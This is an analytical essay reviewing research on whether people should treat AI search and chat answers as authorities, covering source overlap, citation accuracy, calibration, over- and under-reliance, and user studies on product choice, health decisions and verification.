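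Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, give some idea of how often generated answers take sides. In December 2025 they put 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fairly cheap model with access to web search. A thousand were debate questions, such as whether LGBT rights should have legal protection. Of the answers AI Overviews gave to these, 33.4% began with yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's. One or the other took a stance on topics including military robots, immigration law, and restrictions on eating meat to slow global warming. Some of these answers may have given the other side further down. Both systems run on Gemini models, so the difference between them suggests that taking sides is partly a design choice.

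A single confident answer can also hide how easily a small change to the query might have altered it. Grossman and colleagues made trivial changes to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or removing a question mark. They then measured how much the lists of sources overlapped before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. The overlap was 0.49 for AI Overviews, compared with 0.69 when they ran an identical query twice. It was 0.74 for ordinary search, compared with 0.86. The more the sources changed, the more the wording of the overview changed.

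Laypeople often have to judge an authority without understanding the subject. According to Jäger, Grundmann suggests that they can look for signs that require no expertise to recognize, such as a logical mistake or disagreement from other authorities. Disagreement is fairly easy to notice in a search engine's list of links, but a user of a chat system has to rely on the system to report it, or think to ask.

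### Should a search system answer like an expert?

Researchers debated this question before chat systems became popular. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) started from the premise that people with a question want to ask an expert, but use a search engine because they don't have one. Metzler and colleagues argued that a ranked list burdens users by making them search the results for the answer. Language models could write an answer, but they called the models of the time "dilettantes" because the models made things up and could not cite documents to support what they wrote.

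"Rethinking Search" proposed training a single model on the whole collection of documents, so that the model would replace the index and handle finding, ranking and answering. It would combine information from many documents and support each claim with a reference, as a good Wikipedia article does. The paper used "domain expert" to mean a system whose answers were as good as a human expert's, whether or not it understood them. Google researchers wrote the paper, but they described the idea as a research proposal, not a product plan.

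In a 2022 reply, which they developed further in 2024, Chirag Shah and Emily Bender objected that looking for information involves more than receiving an answer. Someone who searches for melatonin might see results from a health service, a sleep charity, a supplement company and a forum. She learns from them who has views on the subject and who has something to sell, and she may realise that she should have asked about insomnia instead. If a system gives her a finished answer, she doesn't see where the claims came from and loses the chance to learn her way around the subject.

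Metzler and colleagues partly answered this, because their system would cite its sources. But a citation attached to a sentence gives the reader less information than a results page. It shows where one claim supposedly came from, but not which pages the system read and rejected. It may also reassure readers who never open it. Shah and Bender's point about learning is harder to answer, though it applies mainly to people who want to learn. Someone who wants to know what year a clinic opened gains little from browsing the available sources.

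In 2020, Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein described the underlying trade-off as the dilemma of the direct answer. A single answer is convenient, but the user loses the diversity of a list, and a system cannot fully provide both. The loss is greatest when a voice assistant reads out one answer, since the listener may not learn that others exist. The loss also depends on the question. A single correct answer to "when was the first cell phone call made" leaves out almost nothing, while a single answer to "should the government restrict meat" leaves out most of what a thoughtful person would want to know.

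Companies have since given users something close to what Metzler and colleagues wanted, but they did it by adding a language model to an ordinary search engine instead of replacing the index. An answer's quality therefore depends partly on which pages the system retrieves for the model.

### Do the sources justify the authority?

Generated answers draw on quite different pages from those that ordinary search ranks highly. Grossman and colleagues measured this on the 7,439 queries for which ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini all returned sources. They divided the number of pages two lists shared by the number of distinct pages across both, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Two lists of nine pages that share three score 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2.

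| Systems compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary search | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary search | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |

Randomness does not explain why Google's ordinary results and its AI products used different sources, because when Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice, the similarity between runs was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. The difference also does not show that the generated answers had worse sources. In a smaller sample, Google's ordinary results differed even more from those of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, than from those of Google's AI products.

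In ordinary search, the top result came from one of the thousand most popular websites 52.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. The generated answers also cited universities and government bodies less often and YouTube, which Google owns, more often. Aral and colleagues, by contrast, had found that summaries linked to popular sites more often. The two teams used different queries and collected them at different times, so either finding may depend on the sample.

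Search engines and AI systems use sources of roughly similar credibility. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 10.6% of the sources in ordinary search had a medium or low credibility rating, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. The gap between ordinary search and AI Overviews is small, and only about half the sources had ratings.

Some good sources are missing from generated answers because their owners opted out. Google lets websites keep their pages out of Gemini's answers, and 21 popular publishers that had done so, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, never appeared among Gemini's sources. AI Overviews are still allowed to use such websites, but cited them less than ordinary search did. A generated answer normally gives no hint of what the system could not read, whereas a human expert who had stopped reading *Nature* would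 probably mention it if asked about new research.

### How accurate are the answers?

Good sources don't help if the answer misreports them. Grossman and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang, who found that about a quarter of the citations in generated search answers did not support the sentence they accompanied. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy errors in 20%. In January 2026 Google removed some of its AI health summaries after *The Guardian* reported that they put users at risk.

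These audits tested older systems than the ones people use now, and the case for treating chat as an authority has become much stronger. By late 2026, the best models answer many expert questions better than most web pages do. The fair comparison is with the pages a user would otherwise have read, and many of those are anonymous, out of date, or written to sell something. Even a good page is written for readers in general, whereas a chat system can apply the specialist literature to a particular person, such as a 68-year-old woman who takes warfarin. If she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the system than by reading a few links and judging for herself, it meets Zagzebski's condition for being an authority for her on that subject.

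Authority on one subject doesn't carry over to another, and skill at hard problems is weak evidence of accuracy about news, people or local facts. A model can often work out the answer to a difficult question in mathematics or pharmacology from what it learned in training, and check its own steps, but it can't work out who won last night's match that way. Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua on the day of the fight, before it had taken place. An AI Overview said Paul had won. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account supported the claim. A more capable model might have noticed that the fight had not happened yet, but it could not have worked out the result by reasoning.

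Google seems cautious about breaking news, since only 8.1% of trending queries produced an overview, but less cautious about people. When Grossman and colleagues asked what individual members of Congress and their recent opponents were known for, they got an overview 93.8% of the time. Gemini's answers to the same questions relied more than ordinary search did on Fandom, a fan-written site, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. Gemini also failed to answer a local query, "lunch spots near me", because it did not have the user's location. Even a system with the location would need a current page to determine which restaurants were open.

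## Trust, reliance and calibration

People may believe a system more or less than its accuracy justifies, so researchers measure trust separately from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which they usually measure by asking people to rate a system or an answer. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting an answer or acting on it. A woman might tell a pollster that she doesn't trust ChatGPT and still skip her melatonin because ChatGPT warned her against taking it with warfarin.

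Calibration is the fit between confidence and accuracy. A person's confidence in a set of answers is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *c*,

P(correct | confidence *c*) = *c*

so that 70% of the answers she is 70% sure of are right. The same formula applies to a language model that attaches a probability to each answer. To estimate how far someone misses this ideal, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose she is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% sure of another 50, of which 30 are right. The gap is 10 points in the first group and zero in the second, so her calibration error is 5 points.

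Good calibration doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong. If a system is right 85% of the time and a user is 85% sure of every answer, she is perfectly calibrated, but she treats its right and wrong answers alike. Two other measures describe what people do with each kind of answer:

Over-reliance = P(accept | wrong)

Under-reliance = P(reject | right)

### More true beliefs and more false ones

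In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot user and a search engine user each see the same 100 answers, of which 85 are right and 15 are wrong. The chatbot user accepts 80 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The search engine user is warier and accepts 70 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones.

| Invented example | Chat user | Links user |
|---|---|---|
| New true beliefs | 80 | 70 |
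| New false beliefs | 12 | 6 |
| Over-reliance | 12/15 = 80% | 6/15 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | 5/85 = 6% | 15/85 = 18% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 80/92 = 87% | 70/76 = 92% |

The chat user ends up with more true beliefs and more false ones than the links user. Her higher trust is well calibrated if she is about 87% sure of the answers she accepts, because that matches their accuracy. If the links user is only 75% sure of the answers he accepts, he is worse calibrated than she is, even though he has fewer false beliefs.

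Which user is better off depends on how harmful mistakes are and how accurate the system is. The chat user gains ten extra true beliefs and six extra false ones, so she does better unless a false belief does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a true one does good. She is probably better off when the questions are about film trivia and worse off when they are about drug interactions. If 98 of the 100 answers were right and both users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, she would gain about 11 extra true beliefs and less than one extra false one.

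However, the links user is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. He accepts 82% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a difference of 42 points, compared with only 14 points for the other user. To fill in a table like this for real people, an experiment has to record which answers they accept and which answers are right. Many experiments record only how much people say they trust an answer.

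### The same text under two labels

Most comparisons of search and chat change several things at once, but Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the text the same. In early 2024 they recruited 4,927 people in the United States, roughly representative of the country in age, gender and ethnicity, and showed each of them Google's AI-generated summaries for nine queries. Five queries were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control would increase or reduce crime. The other four were ordinary searches about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change.

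One group of 814 people was told that generative AI had created the text. Another group of 842 saw the same text in a box like those Google uses for extracts from web pages, and was told that AI had not created it. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral measured trust as the average of the five ratings, with the bias score reversed. They also asked whether people would share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

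On average, the AI label lowered trust by only 0.043 points, equivalent to one participant in 23 marking the text down by a full point and the rest not changing their ratings. Even this small effect may be due to chance. It was just statistically significant by the usual test, but when Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people between groups 500 times, a difference that large appeared in about 27% of the shuffles. The usual test probably overstated the certainty because it treated each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. The label lowered willingness to share by more, 0.141 points, and that result held up under reshuffling.

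Four other groups saw text labelled as AI with something added. Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points, about twice the size of the label's effect. For seven of the queries, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link. This did not detectably change trust. The experiment did not test answers in which every reference was bad.

Another group saw coloured highlighting. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, but the drop may have come almost entirely from answers with only orange highlighting. Trust was 0.338 points lower for those answers than for answers with both colours, so if people saw the two versions about equally often, the version with both colours hardly lowered trust. Li and Aral conclude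 that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, which seems broader than their results support, since nobody saw green alone.

The fall in trust may also have been appropriate. Li and Aral highlighted claims in orange after confirming that the claims conflicted with other evidence online, and a careful reader should trust such claims less. To judge whether readers' trust was well calibrated, we would need to know how accurate the highlighted claims were.

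People responded just as readily to a meaningless signal. Li and Aral showed one group a line giving the percentage of users who had found the information helpful, but they had picked the number at random. Trust was 0.213 points lower when the percentage was between 5 and 35 than when it was between 65 and 95. A paragraph explaining how Google's AI search works, with its pros and cons, had no effect on average.

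Google's system made mistakes of its own in two of the nine answers. The answer about fighting inflation included ways to fight deflation, such as cutting taxes and increasing government spending, and cited an article on deflation. The answer about vaccines gave too narrow an age range for a tetanus booster. Inflation was also the topic on which the AI label clearly lowered trust. The label may have prompted some people to look harder at a bad answer, but with only nine topics the overlap could easily be a coincidence.

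The design does a good job of isolating what people think of AI as an author, but it leaves out most of the other differences between chat systems and search engines. Both groups read a single fluent AI-written text, so the experiment can't show whether such a text earns more trust than a list of search results. Participants had not come up with the questions themselves, could not ask follow-ups, and had no history with the source, whereas someone who has used ChatGPT every day for two years has had time to form a habit of believing it. Any of these differences could raise trust by more than the AI label lowers it. The researchers also told participants beforehand that they might see fictitious information, which may have made both groups more suspicious than usual.

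### Citations that support nothing

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each typed ten questions of their own into a website. They read ChatGPT's answer to each question, which was up to three sentences long, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For about half of those who saw citations, the links came from a Google search on the answer. For the others, the software picked links at random from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about party etiquette.

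Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but that five citations raised trust no more than one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The relevant citations were weaker evidence than they looked, because ChatGPT had written the answer before the search. The links showed where a reader might find support, not where the information came from.

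Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment responded to the quality of citations, unlike those in Li and Aral's. The bad citations were probably easier to spot because Ding and colleagues replaced all the links in an answer, whereas Li and Aral replaced only one. Ding and colleagues' participants also chose their own topics, which they may have known more about.

However, people checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, by moving the mouse over a citation to see its address. They gave these answers lower ratings, but people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it, so checking may not have lowered their trust. Ding and colleagues expected this pattern based on the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. People gave an average rating of 7.55 to answers whose random citations they checked, compared with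 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference is small enough to be chance, so a random citation seems to help an answer only if nobody examines it.

The experiment measured trust but not reliance. Ding and colleagues note that in other research, people who reported more trust in an AI system did not always adopt more of its suggestions.

### How sure an answer sounds

Users also judge an answer by how confident it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. These probabilities often give a fair idea of how likely the model is to be right. Without seeing them, participants read the model's answer with an explanation of it and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

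Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. They call the difference between people's confidence and the model's the "calibration gap". People were also worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which they call the "discrimination gap". Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. That internal confidence contained useful information about the model's reliability, which the default explanations did not convey. Newer models may express doubt better or worse, so the gaps could be a different size today.

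In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The improvement seemed to come from people relying less on wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People may have read "it's not clear" as a remark about medicine rather than a warning about the answer.

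Hedging helps only if the answers the system hedges on are more likely to be wrong than the rest. In the earlier invented example, 15 of 100 answers are wrong. If the chat system hedges on 20 answers, including 10 of the wrong ones, a user who accepts only the unhedged answers ends up with 75 true beliefs and 5 false ones. She has more true beliefs and fewer false ones than the links user. If the system instead hedges on 20 answers at random, about 3 of them will be wrong, and the same user ends up with 68 true beliefs and 12 false ones. That is as many false beliefs as the original chat user has, and 12 fewer true ones.

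Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, ran an experiment that comes close to the second case. They asked 304 people to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions before and after reading an AI system's response to each. The responses contained either one fact and one citation or several of each, and were hedged ("It is not clear"), neutral, or emphatic ("Undoubtedly"). The AI was always right about the factual claims, though the participants didn't know this, so every hedged response to those claims was correct.

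Participants marked their belief on a slider, which Wu and colleagues converted to a scale from −50 (certainly false) to 50 (certainly true). If *x* is the belief before the response, *y* is the belief after it, and *a* is 1 when the AI supports the claim and −1 when it opposes it, then

belief shift = *a* × (*y* − *x*)

Someone who starts at 20, reads that the claim is false and moves to −10 has a shift of −1 × (−30) = 30. She has also switched sides, which Wu and colleagues counted separately. Counting only switches would miss the response's effect on someone who went from nearly certain to barely convinced.

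Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. Emphatic responses also moved people toward the AI's view, but fewer people switched sides. Sounding surer does not always seem to make a system more convincing, at least to people who initially disagree with it.

On the factual claims, the share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after people read the AI's response. The other 20% directly measures under-reliance, since people were rejecting a correct answer. The true figure may be slightly higher, because Wu and colleagues excluded ten people who got less than half the claims right. Some of these rejections were misunderstandings. Across both tasks, people moved away from the AI's position 19.3% of the time, but this fell to 12.2% when Wu and colleagues measured movement against what participants thought the AI had said. People were also more likely to move against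 the AI when it hedged. Because the AI made no factual errors, the experiment can't show whether detail and a neutral tone would have been equally effective at persuading people of wrong answers.

### Why people use what they say they distrust

In surveys, people say they trust search engines far more than AI. YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,000 US adults, calls trust the biggest barrier to wider adoption of AI. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* gives the figures, with 28% of Americans who search online saying they trusted information from an AI assistant, compared with 70% for search engines and 76% for maps and navigation apps. The United States ranked last for trust in AI search among the 19 markets YouGov surveyed.

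About half of US adults use chatbots and 60% read Google's AI Overviews, even though more of them expect AI to harm society than to help it (Southern, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*). In August 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 59% of US adults saw AI summaries in their search results often or extremely often, up from 45% a year before (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*).

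Some people who distrust AI use it without really choosing to, because search engines show them AI summaries anyway. That can't explain why people open ChatGPT, but there are several other explanations.

The people who distrust AI and the people who use it are partly different people. The British consumer group Which? found in September 2025 that 64% of frequent users of AI search tools trusted them to a reasonable or great extent, compared with 31% of less frequent users. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a fifth of people across all the countries surveyed said they trusted answers from AI chatbots, and only 6% did in the UK, according to Press Gazette. But The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the same survey, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust what they get. Only 10% of respondents use them for news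 each week. If the 44% refers to those weekly users, only about 17% of everyone else trusts chatbots, and the overall figure is low mostly because of people who don't use chatbots for news every week.

These surveys can't show whether using AI makes people trust it or trusting it makes them use it, though both are plausible. People who find a system accurate have a reason to trust it more, and people who have been badly misled may stop using it. If they do, trust among users would look high partly because those people are no longer counted as users.

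The wording of the questions also matters. "Do you trust information from a search engine?" could mean trusting it to find good pages or believing the pages it finds. Someone who answers yes may be thinking of her usual newspaper, which she reaches through Google. Search engines lose much of their lead when the question is about news. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that only 32% of respondents to the *Digital News Report* trust news from search engines. People may also count generated summaries as part of a search engine when they answer.

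Among Americans who have seen AI summaries in search results, 58% have at least some trust in the information, up from 53% in 2025, according to Inland News Today's *Americans increasingly say they see AI summaries in search results* (2026), a reprint of Pew's findings. This suggests less hostility than YouGov found towards AI assistants. But "at least some trust" is a low bar, and the two surveys asked different questions, so the figures don't show that Americans trust summaries twice as much as assistants.

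People may also distrust AI in general while trusting most of the answers they get. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rated answers without citations 7.73 out of 10 on average, though they knew that a chatbot had written them. In Li and Aral's experiment, telling people that AI had written a text hardly changed how much they trusted it. The 42-point gap in the YouGov survey is therefore a poor guide to how people will judge a particular answer. Survey respondents have only AI's reputation to go on, but someone reading an answer about melatonin can also consider whether it is clear, fits what she already knows, and seems to address her question. The warm, friendly tone of some chat systems may also influence her.

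It can be reasonable to use a source one doesn't fully trust. A person who thinks a chat system is right 70% of the time might still ask it for dinner ideas, where a bad answer does little harm, or for the name of a drug she can then look up. One daily user told Which? that finding the tools useful "doesn't mean I trust their output implicitly". Many people seem to treat AI as a second opinion. According to Search Engine Journal, 32% of Americans who search with AI assistants use them after trying other sources, twice the share who start with them. For a specific question, 69% of people who search online start with a search engine and 16% start with AI.

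None of these surveys measured the accuracy of the answers people received, so they can't show whether people trust AI too little or too much. The same person may well under-rely on a chat system for pharmacology and over-rely on it for last night's football results. General distrust of AI doesn't protect her much if it doesn't affect what she does with each answer. If she tells a pollster that AI is unreliable but accepts 12 of the 15 wrong answers it gives her, her over-reliance rate is still 80%.

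## What users check, decide and learn

Researchers have also tested how well people find information with each kind of system. They usually give two groups the same task, one with a search engine and the other with a chat system or something similar, and compare how long each group takes and how often its answers are right.

### Choosing a product

For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined they ran a delivery business and chose between two sport utility vehicles five times. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a correct answer. One group used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. The other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered questions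 in its own words but did not retain earlier ones.

For the fifth choice, the researchers picked a vehicle that the tool often got wrong, the Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
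| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the fifth choice, the tool gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer, and all 27 accepted it. The other 24 chose correctly because the way they asked happened to produce the right answer, not because they had caught a mistake. Some rewrote the question in their own words instead of pasting it in, for example, or split it into four or more queries. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results about equally reliable.

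Which tool makes people more accurate overall therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. If *h* is the share of questions like the fifth one, the two groups do equally well when

95.3(1 − *h*) + 47*h* = 92.3(1 − *h*) + 93*h*

which gives *h* ≈ 6%. This is only a rough guide, because the three-point difference on the easy choices could be chance. If it is chance, the tool has no advantage in accuracy to set against even a few bad answers, though it still saves about half the time.

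Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether a warning would help. In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool based on GPT-3, an older model for which the researchers could see the probability of each number it wrote. One group saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red, a second group also saw the rest in green, and a third saw plain text. On the difficult choice, 26% of the plain-text group were right, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Most of the improvement came from people who noticed the red, asked again and got a better answer.

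However, the warnings were unusually reliable. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult choice, so its confidence matched its accuracy. The experiment shows that people will use an accurate warning, but not that models can usually provide one. Even with the warnings, more than 40% of the people who saw red numbers chose the wrong vehicle.

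People can also do better with chat than with search. In *A New Era of Online Search?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 1,526 people in the United States to pick the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to set criteria. Participants used either ChatGPT or Google and could also visit other websites. ChatGPT users were faster and more likely to be right. The gap was larger for theme parks, where the relevant facts were harder to find. According to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, 59% of ChatGPT users picked the right park, compared with 39% of Google users.

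Only 12% of the ChatGPT users visited an outside website, compared with 73% of the Google users, so a large share of the people who picked the wrong park with ChatGPT had probably checked no other source. Yet the Google users still did worse. People make mistakes when they collect and compare facts scattered over many pages, and a chat system can prevent some of those mistakes even if it introduces a few others.

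*How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Bing with Bing Chat, which wrote answers with citations. Users found that Bing Chat took less effort, gave them a better experience and was no less credible. They also felt more successful with it, although according to a later summary by Yazan and colleagues, they did no better on the tasks by objective measures.

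All three comparisons found that chat took less effort, and that it made people less accurate only when the researchers had chosen a question the model was likely to get wrong. The findings on satisfaction are less consistent. Kaiser and colleagues' participants did better with ChatGPT but said they would rather use Google for future searches. The Nuremberg Institute attributes this preference partly to habit and to trust in search engines.

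### Health decisions

The results seem to depend a good deal on whether users know what to ask. A shopper with a list of criteria does, but someone who feels ill may not know which of her symptoms matter.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a health problem described in a scenario. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each used a different chat system, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home,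 which for most was a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service (NHS) site.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They picked the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one in up to 48% of cases.

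When people described the problem, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, averaged over the three, compared with 94.9% when tested alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the person's opening message left out information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invited an answer about stress. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment, in very similar words. One was correctly told to get emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

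People lost more correct answers when they chose which suggestions to believe. The models mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as their users named one. An average conversation contained 2.21 suggested conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions in people's final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, so picking from the model's suggestions at random would have worked almost as well. A model that mentions both a migraine and a brain haemorrhage may include the right answer, but the patient still has to choose between them, which is the hardest part of the diagnosis.

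Doctors deal with the first of these problems by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients by Hampton and colleagues. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one. The written scenarios gave the models much of the information a doctor has to get from a patient by asking, so the 94.9% measures how well a model diagnoses when that information is already provided.

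This may also help explain why the control group did better. An NHS web page on headaches lists the symptoms that call for an ambulance, so a reader can compare them with her own. A chat user has to think of a symptom and decide to mention it. Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it may apply only to common conditions that health websites cover well, like those in their scenarios.

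Standard tests of the models did not predict any of this. A model sometimes scored over 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which its users scored under 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

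People did better with a chat system when finding a service than when working out what was wrong. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025), 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, used either Google or Microsoft's Copilot for eight tasks about finding health services and benefits. Average accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot users did clearly better on two tasks: they more often named the right service for applying for aged care (84% against 58%), and they listed more of the six rules for a mobility allowance (4.67 against 3.43). Google users got more right in three tasks that asked for contact details, such as a phone number or address, though each of those differences could be due to chance.

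The scoring probably favoured Copilot, because it gave points for correct information and took none away for errors. Copilot users wrote much longer answers, with a median of 158 characters compared with 65 for Google users, perhaps because they could paste in what the system had written. Even so, they were less willing than Google users to adopt their tool and thought it took more effort to learn.

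Copilot's users also did better than Copilot alone, which had averaged 58.2% when Simmich pasted in the same questions three times. Bean and colleagues found the reverse. Three attempts are too few to rely on, and Microsoft may have improved Copilot in the two months between the tests. But it would make sense if people helped here, because they can check a phone number against an official website and have no such way to check a diagnosis.

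### Clicking and checking

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) examines ordinary searching, whereas people in an experiment know they are being watched and have no stake in the question. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their Google searches for up to two weeks. For some, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Most of them didn't notice the change.

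About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times on average, 38% less than the 0.61 times for people for whom the extension hid it. Searches that ended without any click were 33% more common among people who saw the overview. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more often, so other websites lost roughly ten visits per 100 searches (42 × 0.23).

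People who click fewer links are not always checking less. Before overviews existed, they often had to open a page just to get the answer, even for something as simple as a film's release date. Agarwal and Sen did not measure whether people ended up with correct answers, but they found that hiding the overviews made no difference to how satisfied people were with their searches or how easily they felt they found information. This is some evidence that overviews don't save people much trouble, though people may not notice saving a few seconds at a time.

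The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chat system, for every search. Those who stayed visited other websites much less than the control group. But many dropped out or installed other extensions to get round the change, so the people who remained were probably unusually keen on AI. London Business School's *How Gen AI is changing online consumer behaviour* describes a similar pattern outside experiments. The school's Anja Lambrecht and Nicolas Padilla, with two colleagues, found that people who take up chat systems search less and browse fewer websites.

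Clicking less would matter little if people checked the answers that needed it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether they do by asking 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed its answer with links, and the researchers deliberately made half of its answers wrong. A button beside the answer opened a Google search, and people could also use any other source.

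Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. 82 people opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who already trusted chatbots checked less. Whether an answer was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. They were more likely to consult websites when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they weren't good at judging this, and thinking a question was hard led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

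Participants who visited more websites did not get more questions right. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which sources conflict, and had used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so anyone who checked with Google was quite likely to meet the same mistake again. Checking should help more on ordinary questions, where most pages are right.

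Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with a second AI system instead, because people who consulted other AI sources were more accurate. However, they also found that individual participants did no better on questions for which they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who use several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of question.

Only 1% of the websites people opened, apart from AI tools, were ones the chatbot had linked to. In *Who says that's true?*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari followed 30 people from varied educational backgrounds as they used both Google and generative AI for everyday dilemmas about science, health and food. This group paid more attention to a chatbot's sources, and many checked whether it had reported the sources it showed accurately. They seldom opened several sources to compare them, and they often accepted a source because they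 recognised the website's name, whoever had written the page.

Checking an answer against its cited source can expose an invented claim but not a bad choice of source. Suppose a chat system's answer is that melatonin is safe to take for life, with a link to a supplement company. A user who opens the link will find the same claim there, so the answer passes her check. A page of search results might also have shown her a hospital's warning.

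She could also ask the chat system why it chose that page, but almost none of the 30 participants challenged the system, asked it for evidence or asked why it had picked those sources.

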